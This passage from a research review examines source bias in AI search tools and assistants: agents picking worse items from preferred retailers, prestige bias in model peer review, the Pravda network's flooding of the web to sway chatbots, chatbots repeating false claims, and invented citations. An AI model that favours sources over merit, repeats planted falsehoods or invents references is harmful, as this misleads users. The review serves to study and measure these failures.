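Studies of live search tools are harder to interpret. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reviews earlier audits, which found that Microsoft Copilot favored mainstream outlets but that AI search tools presented more low-credibility sources than Google News did. Blocked access may explain part of this mixed pattern. FDD (2026), a memo from an American think tank, cites a study by the public relations firm BuzzStream in which 71% of major news sites blocked AI systems from retrieving their pages. If a tool can't open a newspaper's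 site, its failure to cite that newspaper is weak evidence of the model's preferences.

### When a preferred source beats a better item

*Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) measured how much worse off users are when a model prefers certain sources, which a choice between two equal articles cannot show. Twelve models searched the web for products, hotels and research papers in response to 4,822 requests, each with specific requirements, such as a hotel's location or facilities. The search results were real, but the researchers ran the agents themselves instead of testing a commercial product.

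The researchers first compared items that met the same requirements and appeared in the same position in the list. All 12 models preferred products from Walmart, but only two preferred those from Target, a similar retailer. Ten preferred hotels listed on Booking.com, while half of the 12 models avoided Expedia.

They then compared pairs in which one item met one fewer requirement than the other. The table shows how often an agent that selected only one of the two chose the worse item, as a median across models and types of search.

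| Source of the worse item | Source of the better item | Agent chose the worse item |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred | Avoided | 68% |
| Neutral | Neutral | 19% |
| Avoided | Preferred | 2% |

Items from different sites could also differ in ways the list of requirements missed, but the source name itself affected selection. When the researchers attached a preferred site's name to the same item, every model selected it more often in all three types of search.

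Models can learn this bias during post-training if some sources are more reliable than others. Song and colleagues trained models on pairs of items and rewarded them for choosing the better one. If one site had the better item more often, the models came to prefer that site. Training reduced an existing preference for one site when each site was equally likely to have the better item.

Models also relied more on a site's name when information was missing. Supplying the missing details reduced the bias, as did a prompt that countered the model's assumptions about the site. Instructions failed in the news studies, but this prompt may have worked because it addressed a specific mistake instead of just asking for fairness.

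### Does an AI reviewer care where the author works?

Peer review provides a cleaner test, because researchers can change an author's university without changing the paper. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025) had language models act as editors and reviewers for high-quality manuscripts in the physical, biological and social sciences. They randomly varied the authors' institutions, genders and races. Manuscripts attributed to low-prestige institutions received lower quality scores in every field. Relative to men, women also fared worse with the model reviewers when listed at low-prestige institutions than when listed at prestigious ones.

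In another simulation, *Justice in Judgment* (2025), models gave higher ratings to papers whose authors were senior, had published more or worked at high-status institutions. A strong affiliation more often moved a rejected paper above the acceptance threshold, and a weak one more often moved an accepted paper below it. Sometimes the final ratings looked neutral, but the model's "soft scores", a finer measure, still favored prestigious institutions.

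An author's record is some evidence of competence, and a reviewer who can't rerun an experiment might reasonably give it some weight. But the manuscript is much better evidence, and journals often hide authors' names so that reviewers judge only the paper. Hiding the names from an AI reviewer should remove this bias too, unless the text reveals who the authors are.

People also have prestige bias, so it matters whether AI makes it worse. *Who Gets Cited?* (2025) cites earlier findings that institutional prestige bias can persist or modestly increase when language models assist with peer review. These results don't show how often journals' actual decisions have changed.

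### Flooding the web with copies

If models treat copies as separate evidence, someone could influence them by publishing the same false claim many times. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites, is an organized attempt to do this. *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology*, from the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, reports that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024 that spread 207 false claims, or about 17,000 articles per claim. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network aims to influence chatbots rather than persuade readers directly.

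NewsGuard regularly tests live versions of leading chatbots on false claims. In early 2025, it found that chatbots repeated claims from the Pravda network 33% of the time, according to Mezha, a Ukrainian news site. In NewsGuard's *May 2025 — AI Misinformation Monitor of Leading AI Chatbots* (2025), chatbots either repeated the network's claims or failed to respond 24% of the time.

The rate at which chatbots repeated false news claims in general rose from 18% in 2024 to 35% in 2025. Mezha lists 2025 rates from 10% for Claude to 57% for Inflection's Pi. NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) reports a rate of more than 28% for 11 chatbots tested on ten claims.

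These percentages do not estimate how often an ordinary user will see a falsehood, because only some of NewsGuard's prompts are neutral questions about a claim. Others are worded as if the claim were true, or as if the user were trying to spread it. NewsGuard defends this choice on the grounds that some people use chatbots in these ways. The sample of ten claims is also small, so a few unusually persuasive ones could change the result.

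The rise between 2024 and 2025 doesn't show that flooding became more effective, either. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) points out that developers had made chatbots less likely to decline questions and had given them web access. A chatbot that refuses to answer can't repeat a false claim, so some of the increase may come from questions that chatbots would previously have declined.

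The audits also can't separate the effect of repetition from that of a single bad source. The Decoder describes a fabricated story that a Moldovan politician, Igor Grosu, had compared Moldovans to a "flock of sheep". Six of ten chatbots repeated it as fact, and Perplexity cited social media posts as evidence. If reliable sites have not covered a rumor, a search may find only one false page. A model that accepts almost any single report, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did in Metales and colleagues' experiment, can be misled without much repetition.

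A better test would vary the number of copies of an unreliable page while keeping the number of reliable pages fixed. If ten thousand copies had no more effect than one, search tools would mainly need to check the quality of the pages they find. Removing duplicates would also help if more copies did more harm.

Copies can also influence a model through its training text. *State Media Influences LLM Responses* summarizes research suggesting that significant portions of AI training material reflect national propaganda. This influence is harder for users to detect because models typically don't cite sources for what they learned in training.

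### From one answer to an apparent consensus

These preferences could affect what people believe if model-written text makes disagreement less visible. In Liu and colleagues' study, 19% of people's citations criticized or contrasted with earlier work, compared with 11% to 17% of the models' citations. When the original sentence was critical, the models' replacement was also critical only 35% to 51% of the time, and 12.5% to 31% of the time it cited a paper in support instead. Readers of the models' versions would therefore see more agreement than in the originals.

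A recent finding that challenges an accepted view could receive little support or criticism from the models, even if it is correct. Newer work has had less time to gather citations, so a preference for highly cited papers puts it at a disadvantage. When the models did write critical citations, they chose papers that were 1.6 to 3.3 years older than the ones people chose. Giving GPT-5.1 live web search did not make its citations noticeably more critical.

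Models also have less information about recent work. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models for references in four fields. Overall, the rate of invented references was 19 percentage points higher when the models were asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. A researcher who discards the invented references may therefore be left with an older view of the field.

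Agreement between models can help identify these invented references, because models seldom invent the same title. When at least three models suggested the same work, it existed 95.6% of the time. But the check would probably also exclude real papers that only one model suggests, and it could become less reliable if false references enter the scientific record. Naser notes that some have already passed peer review at conferences, and other authors may then copy them.

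Alemohammad and colleagues simulated what happens when models also cite papers that models wrote. They started each of eight models with their 120 real papers, and after every round they added 120 articles the model had written to its collection. By the twelfth round, real papers made up about 8% of the collection but received 15.6% of the citations, so the models still favored them. The models also cited a real paper more often when it was available than they had at the start, but most citations went to AI-written papers.

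Labeling AI-written text might make models more cautious. AlphaGalileo's *AI evaluates texts without bias—until source is revealed* describes research in which most models agreed slightly less with arguments they were told another AI had written. But AI-written text on the web often has no label. If ten websites publish reworded versions of one chatbot's answer, a later model may treat them as ten independent sources, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did with the reworded news reports in Metales and colleagues' experiment.
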